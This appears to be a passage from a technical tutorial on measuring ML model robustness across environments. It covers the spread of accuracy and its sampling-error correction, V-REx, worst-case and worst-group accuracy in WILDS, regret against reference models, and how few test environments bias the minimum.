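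The standard deviation also depends on how much the environments differ in difficulty. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong in one hospital and 25% in another. A model that always gives the correct diagnosis would have measured accuracies of 95% and 75%, so its standard deviation would be 10 points. It makes sense to compare standard deviations between models tested in the same environments, but a higher value on one dataset than on another is weak evidence about the models.

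The VLCS results in the first section suggest that differences in difficulty between environments greatly affect the standard deviation in practice. ERM and the earlier method had standard deviations of 12.6 and 11.4 points over the four environments. The differences between the two methods' accuracies were 2.1, −4.3, 2.8 and 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of only 3.5. Both methods were far more accurate on Caltech photographs than on the others, and taking the differences removes most of that shared pattern.

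### Spread over environments and spread over training runs

When a table has a column headed only "Std", readers can easily mistake the spread over training runs for the spread across environments. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) has a table that gives ERM a mean of 62.76 and a "Std" of 1.16 on VLCS. Readers might take this to mean that ERM was almost equally accurate in all four environments.

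The caption of a fuller table in the appendix explains these figures. Ye and colleagues trained each algorithm 12 times on three of the environments, and in each run they recorded the lowest accuracy over all four. The mean and "Std" describe those 12 minimums. Another table in the same paper gives average accuracies on held-out examples from the three training environments, which are enough to calculate a spread across them:

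| | Caltech | LabelMe | VOC | Standard deviation across the three environments | Lowest accuracy over four environments, mean of 12 runs | Standard deviation of the lowest accuracy over 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.29 | 73.62 | 77.07 | 11.4 | 62.76 | 1.16 |
| Mixup | 99.32 | 74.36 | 78.84 | 10.9 | 63.91 | 1.57 |
| gDRO | 95.79 | 70.95 | 75.25 | 10.8 | 60.17 | 2.56 |
| IRM | 49.44 | 44.76 | 41.17 | 3.4 | 31.33 | 13.44 |

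Mixup trains on blends of examples, gDRO minimises the loss in the worst training environment, and IRM tries to learn features for which the same final layer is best in every environment. For ERM, the spread in accuracy across environments was about ten times the spread over runs. IRM's accuracy instead varied a lot between runs but, on average, little between environments.

IRM is also a real example of a model like C. It has by far the lowest standard deviation across environments, but its best accuracy is 24 points below ERM's worst. Ye and colleagues attribute IRM's poor results to their use of default hyperparameters, so these results are weak evidence of how well IRM could do.

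The appendix table also gives ERM's average accuracy over the three training environments, with a standard deviation of 11.64. That is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since ERM's lowest accuracy varied by only 1.16 points. The 11.64 is probably the standard deviation of all 36 accuracies, from 12 runs in three environments. If so, the table uses "std" in two senses.

A confidence interval for the average describes uncertainty about the average, not how much accuracy varies across environments. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) discusses models that classify images after seeing only a few labelled examples of each class. Researchers test such a model on many small tasks and report its average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. This interval is often very narrow because it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If accuracy had a standard deviation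 of 10 points across 10,000 tasks, the interval would be about ±0.2 points.

Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of stability that doesn't compare accuracies. They estimate how the parameters of a model's final layer would change if one training environment had slightly more weight, then measure how much this change differs between environments. As a baseline, they repeat the calculation after shuffling all the examples between environments. For ERM and Mixup, the result was nearly the same as the baseline, which suggests that their 11-point spread in accuracy came mostly from differences in difficulty between the environments. For gDRO, the result was clearly above the baseline, although gDRO's spread in accuracy was slightly smaller than ERM's. Its worst-case accuracy was also lower than ERM's, which could be predicted from the new measure but not from the standard deviation across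 the three environments.

### How sampling error inflates the spread

Even if a model's true accuracy is the same everywhere, its measured accuracies will differ because each comes from a finite number of examples. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the size of this effect. They study differences between groups of people, but the same algebra applies to environments. Suppose environment k has true accuracy a_k and the measured accuracy A_k has standard error σ_k. If the sampling errors are independent, the expected variance with divisor K − 1 is

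$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k-\bar{A})^2\right] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar{a})^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}.$$

The observed variance is therefore, on average, the true variance between environments plus the average sampling variance. With 100 examples per environment and a true accuracy near 80%, each standard error is about √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. An observed standard deviation of 5 points implies a true one of about √(25 − 16) = 3 points. This calculation uses divisor K − 1; with divisor K, the amount to subtract is (K − 1)/K times as large.

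The estimate of 3 points is very uncertain. Across five environments of this size, a model whose true accuracy is the same in each would show a standard deviation of 5 points or more about 18% of the time.

Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) credit the correction to the statistician William Cochran, who introduced it in 1954. Subtracting the sampling variance can give a negative result, which is conventionally replaced with zero, as in the slides. The result is negative for model B in the worked example. Its observed variance is 2.5 with divisor K − 1, but its average sampling variance is 3.9, mostly because environment 5 has only 100 examples. The data therefore give no evidence that B's true accuracy varies across environments. For model A, the correction only reduces the standard deviation from 14.6 to 14.4.

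Other measures of spread, such as the average absolute deviation, are also too high on average. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who trusts the inflated figure may retrain a model to fix a disparity that hardly exists, and make the model less accurate for everyone. Comparing different ways of dividing the data into environments can also mislead, because smaller environments have larger sampling errors.

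Developers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating a statistic on many random resamples of the test data. Lum and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem, because resampling adds its own sampling variance. They propose a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts both the original sampling variance and the variance added by resampling. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, differences between groups were statistically significant with uncorrected measures but not with the double correction.

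In leave-one-environment-out testing, randomness in training also adds to the spread. Averaging each accuracy over several runs reduces this effect.

### What the average and standard deviation reveal about the minimum

A paper that reports only the average and standard deviation still gives some information about the lowest accuracy. With divisor K, the minimum must satisfy

$$\bar{A} - s\sqrt{K-1} \;\le\; A_{\min} \;\le\; \bar{A} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{K-1}}.$$

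To derive the lower limit, let d be the distance from the average down to the minimum. The other K − 1 accuracies must together lie d above the average. Their squared deviations are smallest when they share this amount equally, and then add up to d²/(K − 1). The K squared deviations add up to Ks², so

$$Ks^2 \ge d^2 + \frac{d^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,d^2, \qquad \text{which gives } d \le s\sqrt{K-1}.$$

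For the upper limit, write each accuracy as A_min + x_k, where x_k is at least zero. The x_k add up to Kd. Their squares have the largest possible sum, K²d², when a single environment accounts for the whole amount. The variance is the average of the x_k² minus d², so

$$s^2 \le \frac{K^2d^2}{K} - d^2 = (K-1)\,d^2, \qquad \text{which gives } d \ge \frac{s}{\sqrt{K-1}}.$$

For model A, with an average of 84.0 and a standard deviation of 13.0, the limits on the minimum are 57.9 and 77.5. Its minimum is 58, very near the lower limit, because A does badly in one environment and about equally well in the other four. Model D has the opposite pattern and does unusually well in one environment. Its limits are 71.4 and 81.5, and its minimum of 80 is near the upper one.

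The range is often too wide to show which method has the higher minimum. On VLCS, it is 55.6% to 70.1% for ERM and 56.2% to 69.3% for the earlier method, which is nearly the same, but the actual minimums are 63.3% and 67.6%. Some researchers use the average minus a fixed multiple of s as a combined score, but this cannot replace the minimum for the same reason.

With only two environments, both limits equal Ā − s, so the average and standard deviation determine the minimum exactly. The range widens as K grows, and with 50 environments the minimum could lie anywhere from one seventh of a standard deviation to seven standard deviations below the average.

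### V-REx: training for equal losses

If unequal performance is a sign that a model relies on spurious features, a developer could try to prevent it during training. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the losses across training environments. If R_e(θ) is the average loss in training environment e, and there are m such environments, V-REx minimises

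$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big).$$

The variance has divisor m, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β = 0 and the training environments are the same size, V-REx is the same as ERM. As β grows, making the losses equal becomes more important than making them small.

The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters, shows how the penalty works:

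$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e(\theta) - \bar{R}(\theta)\big)\right]\nabla R_e(\theta),$$

where R̄ is the average of the m losses. An environment with a higher loss than average has more influence on the next step. If an environment's loss is far enough below average, its weight becomes negative, and training then pushes its loss up. For example, with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and β = 20, the weights are −1 and 3. Krueger and colleagues accept that this is counter-intuitive, but argue that it can be necessary for good OOD performance.

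Colored MNIST shows why. In their version, colour predicts the label correctly in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model that uses colour has different losses in the two training environments. The simplest way to make the losses equal without giving up all accuracy is to use shape instead. The table gives accuracies in percent:

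| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Minimising the highest training loss | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

V-REx scores about 16 points lower in training and more than 50 points higher in the test. Krueger and colleagues note that some results in this table come from tuning on the test data, so those results show what is possible rather than what a developer could expect.

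The researchers also prove a more general result for linear models. Suppose each training environment fixes one feature at a chosen value. If the model has the wrong coefficient for that feature, its mean squared error is a quadratic function of the value, so at most two values can give the same error. If every feature is fixed at three different values across the environments, the errors can therefore all be equal only if every coefficient matches the true causal effect. The proof assumes that the data include all the causes of the target and that the target is equally noisy in every environment.

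#### When equal losses mislead

The small example from the first section shows why the assumption about noise matters. There, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The noise in Y has variance E², which differs between environments, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone, with the correct slope of 1, gives a mean squared error of 1 when E = 1 and 9 when E = 3. Using X₂ as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both environments. A strong V-REx penalty would therefore lead the model to drop the cause and rely on the effect, which would work well until a new environment changed the relationship between Y and X₂.

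Krueger and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. V-REx recovered the causal coefficients well when the noise in the effects varied between environments, but badly when the noise in the target varied. In one task with varying target noise, the average squared error in the coefficients of non-causal features was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.1 for IRM. They tried to correct for the different noise levels by subtracting the target's variance from the loss in each environment, but this did not help.

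Losses can also become equal because a network has memorised its training data. On Colored MNIST, long training with ERM reduced the V-REx penalty almost to zero, even though the objective did not include it, because the network fitted nearly every training example. If the penalty is strong at the start of training, the model can satisfy it by giving the same prediction for every image. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data, when the model had learned useful features but had not yet memorised the examples.

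#### Tests on other data

V-REx had much less effect on DomainBed. Krueger and colleagues tested it on four of the datasets and compared its average accuracies with published ERM results. V-REx scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST (ERM scored 52.0%), 77.9% on VLCS (77.4%), 85.8% on PACS (85.7%) and 66.7% on Office-Home (67.5%).

The large advantage on Colored MNIST had disappeared, probably because of how the researchers chose hyperparameters. In DomainBed, they kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. Models that use colour do better on those images, so this procedure favours settings under which V-REx has little effect.

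In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They propose a slightly different penalty and a theory-based way to set its strength, but claim only that the new penalty can find an invariant predictor "under certain conditions".

In 2021, Ye and colleagues tested V-REx on simulated data with five training environments and equal noise in the target. The theory predicts that V-REx should do well under these conditions. The average squared error in the non-causal coefficients was 0.03 for V-REx, 0.11 for IRM and 0.58 for ERM.

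They also trained V-REx on Colored MNIST with β between 0 and 1,000. Stronger penalties gave higher worst-case accuracy over all the environments the dataset can produce. But in a test environment where colour agreed with the label in 70% of images, accuracy was highest at β = 50. That model did worse than random guessing in its worst environment.

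## Worst-case accuracy and how it is used

Worst-case accuracy, A_min, is a model's lowest accuracy in any tested environment. High accuracies elsewhere cannot offset a low one, as they can in an average. A model that does equally badly everywhere has a low A_min, even though its standard deviation is zero. But A_min comes from a single environment, so it depends heavily on which environments the developer tested and how hard the hardest one is.

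### Four meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" for at least four quantities. The simplest is A_min. Testing the same model in one more environment can lower A_min but never raise it, so comparing a minimum over four environments with a minimum over forty is misleading.

The worst case over all environments also covers those that nobody tested. Apart from sampling error, it cannot be higher than A_min, because the tested environments are among those it covers. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers have to specify which environments are possible. In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to allow every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution:

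$$\{Q : \operatorname{Dist}(Q, P_{\text{train}}) \le \rho\}.$$

A larger ρ allows more distributions, so it can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Another approach is to consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. If a model misclassifies 10% of examples and the minimum share is 10% or less, its worst-case accuracy is zero, because the misclassified examples are themselves one of the subpopulations. Some researchers therefore consider only shifts in chosen features, such as patients' ages. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) derive bounds on a language model's worst-case performance when some features are unrecorded, given an assumption about how strong the effect of those features is.

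Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over labelled groups, such as toxic comments that mention women. Groups can overlap, and they often depend on the correct answer. A developer cannot know whether a comment belongs to a "toxic" group until someone has labelled it, but usually knows which hospital an image came from before the model classifies it.

"Worst case" can also refer to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an input to cause an error. If the attacker can change each input x_i by any δ_i no larger than ε, accuracy under attack is

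$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an error. This is an average of minimums, because the attacker chooses the most damaging change for each input separately. A_min is a minimum of averages. Martin Arjovsky's PhD thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, treats the possible attacks as a further set of environments, each with a distribution close to the training one. But a new scanner may change every image by much more than ε, so accuracy under attack is a poor guide to accuracy in a new hospital.

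### The minimax objective

A developer who wants the best possible worst case looks for the model f that solves

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where R^e(f) is the model's expected loss in environment e, and the set E_all contains every environment it could meet. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, R^e(f) is one minus the accuracy, and the solution is the model with the highest worst-case accuracy over E_all. Arjovsky traces this approach to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945.

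The argument for it is that developers often don't know where people will use a model. A patient in a hospital where the model is 58% accurate gains nothing from its 92% accuracy in another hospital. The minimum also provides a guarantee that the average does not. If environment k has weight w_k and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k \;\ge\; A_{\min}.$$

This holds for any weights, so the true minimum is a lower limit on accuracy for every mixture of the tested environments. In the worked example, the limit is 58% for model A and 80% for models B and D. The limit does not apply to mixtures that include an untested environment.

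The main alternative is to assign a probability to each possible environment and minimise the expected loss. Arjovsky's thesis accepts that this would make perfect sense, but argues that developers can seldom express what they know about future environments as a probability distribution, and that even when they can, the calculations are often intractable.

Neither difficulty is serious for a company that runs five hospitals and knows how many patients each one has. A weighted average gives a better estimate of the total number of errors than the minimum, which could depend entirely on a hospital with 1% of the patients. The company might still use the minimum if it owes patients at every hospital a certain standard of care, or if better results elsewhere cannot make up for the harm caused by errors at one site.

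Minimising the highest loss over the training environments does not generally minimise it over all environments. Arjovsky shows this with a variant of the small example from the first section, in which the strength of the effect changes between environments instead of the noise:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}.$$

X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and β is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Using X₁ as the prediction of Y gives a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. Using X₂/15 gives an error of 0.23 in both training environments, so its worst-case error across them is lower. But in a new environment with β = −200, its error is about 411. If β can take any value, the worst-case error is unbounded for every linear predictor that uses X₂.

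### How WILDS scores its datasets

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications and chose a score for each with advice from experts in its field. When all the test environments are new to the model, they usually aim for a low average error. When the test environments also occur in the training data but in different proportions, they usually aim to minimise the highest error in any environment, because they want the model to work for every subpopulation. Some datasets combine the two situations.

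Four of the ten datasets have a score based on the worst results. The table gives ERM's results on the OOD test data. These are percentages, except for PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

| Dataset | Task | Score | Overall result | Result by the chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Identify land use in satellite images | Lowest accuracy over five world regions | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Lowest accuracy over 16 groups | 92.2 | 56.0 |
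| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The other six use some kind of average. In Camelyon17, for example, the OOD test data comes from one hospital, so a minimum over hospitals would equal the average.

#### Worst region

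FMoW has far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from the other regions. Koh and colleagues use the lowest regional accuracy because they want models to work equally well in every region, including those with few images. They trained the models on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 or later. ERM's accuracy was 59.1% in Oceania, 55.7% in the Americas, 55.6% in Europe, 55.4% in Asia and 32.3% in Africa. Its overall accuracy of 53.0% is only two or three points below the results for Asia, Europe and the Americas, so it gives little sign of the low accuracy in Africa.

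A shortage of training images cannot be the whole explanation, since Oceania also has few images but the highest accuracy. On test images from before 2013, ERM's accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, the second highest of the five regions, and Europe's was the lowest at 58.4%. A developer who tested the model only on these older images would have found no problem in Africa. Koh and colleagues think part of the drop may come from the mix of categories, because African images show fewer recreational facilities and more single-unit housing than images from elsewhere.

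#### Worst group

For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues measure accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". This gives 16 groups.

The comments are split by label because most are not toxic. Of the test comments that mention men, 12,092 are non-toxic and 2,203 are toxic. A model that flags nothing is 85% accurate on these comments overall but 0% accurate on the toxic ones. Without the split, two identities could also have the same accuracy even if the model often flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other.

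The score depends on which groups the researchers defined. Koh and colleagues merged some identities to make larger groups, and left out mentions of mental illness because there were too few examples. They warn that models may do badly on comments that mention several identities, but such comments are too rare to estimate accuracy reliably. Their score also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed toxic comments, which may not suit every website.

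#### Tenth percentile

In the Amazon dataset, each reviewer is an environment, and each reviewer in the test data has 75 reviews. ERM's accuracy per reviewer ranged from 12% to 100%, so the worst-case accuracy would be its accuracy on one person's reviews, 9 right out of 75.

Koh and colleagues instead use the 10th percentile, the accuracy that a tenth of reviewers fall at or below. This follows a convention in federated learning, where developers train a shared model on data held on many users' devices. ERM's average accuracy was 71.9%, and its 10th percentile was 53.8%. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, sampling error alone would give a 10th percentile of 65.4%. Sampling error could therefore explain about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. The remaining 11.6 points suggest that the model is less accurate for some reviewers.

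#### Urban and rural areas

PovertyMap models estimate the wealth of places in African countries absent from the training data. Because urban areas are wealthier on average than rural ones, a model that only distinguishes towns from countryside can achieve a good overall correlation between estimated and actual wealth, even if it cannot tell a poor village from a richer one. Koh and colleagues calculate the correlation separately for urban and rural areas and use the lower of the two. Unlike overall accuracy, which always lies between the lowest and highest group accuracies, an overall correlation can be higher than the correlation in either group.

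### Selecting and accepting models

Developers can also use worst-case accuracy to choose between models. They should measure it on validation data that is separate from the test data. WILDS provides OOD validation sets for this purpose, such as photographs from cameras used in neither the training data nor the test data.

The results on CivilComments show how much the criterion can matter. The second model in the table was trained with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest.

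| | Validation, average | Validation, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.3 | 50.5 | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.1 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 70.0 |

A developer who selects by average validation accuracy would choose ERM, but one who selects by worst-group accuracy would choose group DRO. Group DRO's average test accuracy is 2.3 points lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is 14 points higher.

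On FMoW, ERM had the highest average and worst-region accuracy on both the validation and the test data. But its worst-region accuracy fell from 48.9% on the validation images, which came from 2013 to 2015, to 32.3% on the later test images. Selecting by worst-case accuracy can therefore pick the right model even when the validation figure greatly overestimates later performance.

A third use is as an acceptance threshold. A developer might deploy a model only if its worst-case accuracy is at least 75%, which means it must reach 75% in every tested environment. In the worked example, models B and D pass and A and C fail. A 75% threshold on average accuracy would also let A pass, despite its 58% accuracy in environment 5.

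A failure also shows which environment is the problem. The developer could deploy model A in environments 1 to 4, where its accuracy is at least 89%, and withhold it from environment 5. But each additional test environment makes the threshold harder to pass, so a developer who wants approval has an incentive to test in as few as possible. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore specify the environments in advance.

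### Recent results for language models

Large pretrained models have raised accuracy on many tasks, but recent papers still find big differences between average and worst-case accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests two sizes of the open language model Qwen3 on multiple-choice tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) fine-tunes two models on artificial multi-step reasoning tasks, then tests them on changed versions of those tasks. The table gives accuracies in percent. For the last two models, the averages are calculated from the results for three kinds of changed task.

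| | In-distribution | Average over shifts | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73.3 | 57.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1 | 80.4 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 100 | <0.1 | 0 |

The two smaller Qwen3 models did worst on Banking77, a dataset in which the model has to pick what a bank's customer wants from a long list. Among the other shifts, changing how common each class was did not reduce accuracy, and adding new classes reduced it by only four or five points. These milder shifts raise the average. The larger model was better by every measure in the table, but its worst result was still 25 points below its average.

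The smaller model's confidence on Banking77 was also misleading. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user could not have relied on the model's confidence to recognise a bad environment.

In the reasoning experiment, by contrast, the average and the minimum lead to the same conclusion. Both models scored 100% on the familiar tasks. When the test combined familiar operations in new ways, LLaMA3-8B gave exactly the right answer 8.52% of the time and Qwen3-14B-Instruct 0.01%. Both scored zero on the other two kinds of changed task. The tasks are narrow and artificial, so the results don't imply that the models would fail as badly on ordinary questions.

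### Coloured digits: when the tests share a shortcut

Worst-case accuracy is useful only if the model's weakness lowers its accuracy in at least one of the tested environments. Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits from the previous section, shows what happens when no such environment is tested.

The table adds three environments that the developer did not test to the earlier comparison between a model that uses only colour and one that uses only the digit's shape. Accuracies are in percent.

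| Share of images where colour agrees with the label | 90% (tested) | 85% (tested) | 80% (tested) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour model | 90 | 85 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Digit model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Over the tested environments, the colour model has the higher average accuracy (85%) and the higher minimum (80%), and the digit model is better only on standard deviation. But if colour can reverse so that it never agrees with the label, the worst-case accuracy over all possible environments is 0% for the colour model and 75% for the digit model.

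The digit model has the higher worst-case accuracy only if the developer tests at least one environment where colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. Adding any number of environments with agreement between 80% and 90% would not help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) reports the 17.1% test accuracy for ERM given in the previous section. A model that used only colour would have scored 10% in that test environment, so the network relied mainly on colour but also made some use of shape.

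This example doesn't show that the minimum is the wrong statistic. If colour agreed with the label at least 80% of the time wherever people used the model, the colour model would be more accurate everywhere and the developer should choose it. The right choice depends on which environments are possible, and we can't determine that from the three accuracies or any statistic calculated from them. A developer who suspects a shortcut can create an environment without it, for example by colouring the digits at random. This is easy with digits but much harder with chest X-rays, where the developer may not know what the shortcut is.

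### Very hard environments and regret

An environment that is hard for every model, for example because its images are blurred or its labels are unreliable, may determine the worst-case accuracy of all the models being compared. Arjovsky concedes this about the minimax objective in his thesis, and notes that the objective cannot distinguish between two models that do equally well in the hardest environments, even if one does worse in an easy environment.

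One reply is to measure how far a model falls short of what is achievable in each environment. This shortfall is called regret. If a reference model has accuracy A_k^ref in environment k, the regret there and the worst-case regret are

$$r_k = A_k^{\text{ref}} - A_k, \qquad r_{\max} = \max_k r_k.$$

In the following invented example, the reference is the best model anyone has trained for each kind of scan. The figures are accuracies in percent, with regret in brackets.

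| | Clear scans | Blurred scans | Minimum accuracy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95 | 70 | | |
| Model P | 80 (15) | 68 (2) | 68 | 15 |
| Model Q | 93 (2) | 66 (4) | 66 | 4 |

Model P has the higher minimum accuracy because it is two points better than Q on blurred scans. But no model does well on blurred scans, and P is 13 points worse than Q on clear scans. Worst-case regret takes this into account and favours Q.

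Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that training a model to minimise the worst-case loss does not guarantee a small regret under every test distribution. They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead, and prove that under suitable conditions this keeps regret low under every test distribution. Arjovsky describes an older variant that subtracts a fixed baseline, such as the variance of the target, from the loss in each environment. This stops an environment from dominating training merely because its targets vary more.

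#### Reference models in practice

For example, Koh and colleagues trained a second model for FMoW on the same number of images, but took half of them from the later period. On the later test images, its accuracy was 57.4% overall and 48.6% in its worst region. They don't name that region, but the model's accuracy in Africa must have been at least 48.6%. The original model scored 32.3% there, so its regret in Africa was at least 16.3 points, compared with 4.4 points over all regions. Most of its failure in Africa therefore came from the shift rather than from inherently harder images. The regions probably still differ somewhat in difficulty, since even the second model was 8.8 points less accurate in its worst region than overall.

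Regret also works for tasks without a single correct answer. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the responses of three language models with those of a reference model, called an oracle, when users' prompts differ from those in training. On average, the models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the prompts came from a different time. They lost 88% and won 2% when the prompts came from different user groups, and lost 88% and won 1% when the prompts came from different places. The average loss rate of 73% therefore understates the loss rate for new user groups and new places.

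The main practical drawback is that a reference model needs labelled training data from every environment. Koh and colleagues could not train one for each group in CivilComments because some groups had too little data, such as comments that mention Black people, which make up less than 4% of the training data. They therefore could not rule out that some groups have lower accuracy partly because annotators disagree more about those comments. Regret will also be too low in any environment where the reference model is itself poor.

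Regret does not compensate for missing environments either. In the coloured-digits example, the best possible model for each tested environment follows colour. The colour model therefore has zero regret in all three, while the digit model has a regret of up to 15 points. In an environment where colour is fully reversed, a reference model trained there can be 100% accurate. If the developer also tests this environment, the worst-case regret is 100 points for the colour model and 25 for the digit model.

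A model with low regret can still be unsafe to use. On blurred scans, model P is within two points of the best available model but still misclassifies almost a third of them. An acceptance threshold should normally apply to accuracy rather than regret, because a wrong diagnosis is no less harmful to the patient when other models would have made the same mistake.

### Changes outside the worst environment

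Another objection to the minimum is that it ignores the model's accuracy in the other environments. Any two models that each fail completely in some environment have the same minimum, zero. This happened with the two fine-tuned models in the reasoning experiment, although LLaMA3-8B solved more of the tasks that combined familiar operations.

When methods are ranked by worst-case accuracy, a small difference in the minimum can also outweigh large differences elsewhere. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* ranks image classifiers by their lowest accuracy over many small tasks, and argues that developers should maximise this if they want such classifiers to be usable in practice. The method S2M2_R was 3.64 points less accurate than LR-DC on average but 0.25 points more accurate in the worst task. Maximising worst-case accuracy is reasonable when one very bad task would make a product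 useless, but gaining 0.25 points in a single task seems a weak reason to give up 3.64 points on average.

The usual reply is to report the average beside the minimum, as Koh and colleagues do for FMoW, CivilComments and Amazon. Readers can then see how much average accuracy is lost in exchange for a higher minimum. Arjovsky's thesis suggests also requiring the chosen model to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available model is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. In the worked example, this requirement breaks the tie between B and D by ruling out B.

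Critics of equality-based measures also worry about "levelling down", which means making results more equal by worsening the good ones without improving the bad ones. Worst-case accuracy does not reward this, because lowering a model's accuracy in any environment can never raise its minimum, but it does not penalise it either. If D's accuracy in environment 1 fell from 98% to 80%, its average would fall from 84.8% to 81.2% but its minimum would stay at 80%. The standard deviation rewards such a loss, as the previous section explained.

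Choosing the model with the highest minimum accuracy can mean large losses in accuracy for some users. Model C's minimum is 12 points higher than A's, but C is 19 to 22 points less accurate in the other four environments. Users in environment 5 benefit, so this is not levelling down in the strict sense. Whether the benefit justifies the losses depends on how many people use the model in each environment and how serious the errors are.

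Training aimed at the worst case can also lower accuracy everywhere. On FMoW, Koh and colleagues used group DRO to reduce the highest loss across years. The resulting model was less accurate than ERM in all five regions. The differences were small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and some may be due to variation between training runs. Worst-region accuracy, measured in Africa, fell from 32.3% to 30.8%. It would not have changed if accuracy had fallen only in the other four regions and stayed above 32.3% in each.

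## Estimating the worst case from few environments and few examples

The lowest measured accuracy, A_min, can overestimate worst-case accuracy because a test covers only some of the environments a model could encounter and may miss the hardest ones. A_min also underestimates, on average, the lowest true accuracy in the tested environments. Each accuracy is measured on a limited number of examples, and the lowest of several noisy measurements is often one that is too low by chance.

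### Too few environments

Suppose a model's error rates in all possible environments vary uniformly between a and b. A developer draws K environments independently and measures each error rate exactly. The highest of the K error rates, M, is at most x only if all K of them are, so

$$P(M \le x) = \left(\frac{x-a}{b-a}\right)^K.$$

The expected value of M is b minus the integral of this probability from a to b:

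$$\mathbb{E}[M] = b - \int_a^b \left(\frac{x-a}{b-a}\right)^K dx = b - \frac{b-a}{K+1} = \frac{a + bK}{K+1}.$$

*Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* proves this result and uses it to support a measure that combines the worst error with the gap between the worst and best errors. For a model whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 90% across environments, the true worst case is 60%, but the expected minimum is 66% with four environments and 61.4% with twenty. The minimum also varies more with few environments, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points for four and 1.4 points for twenty.

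A uniform distribution can understate the problem, because it makes environments near the worst case as common as any others, and serious failures may be much rarer. The chance that K independent draws include at least one of the worst 5% of environments is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 18.5% for K = 4, 64% for K = 20 and 95% for K = 59. Suppose accuracy is 20% in those environments and at least 60% everywhere else. A developer with four test environments will miss the failure about four times out of five, and A_min will then be at least 40 points too high.

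By the same calculation, a developer who tests 59 environments can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all environments have an accuracy at or above the lowest one observed, A_min. With four environments, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 47% do. Neither result puts a lower bound on accuracy in the remaining environments.

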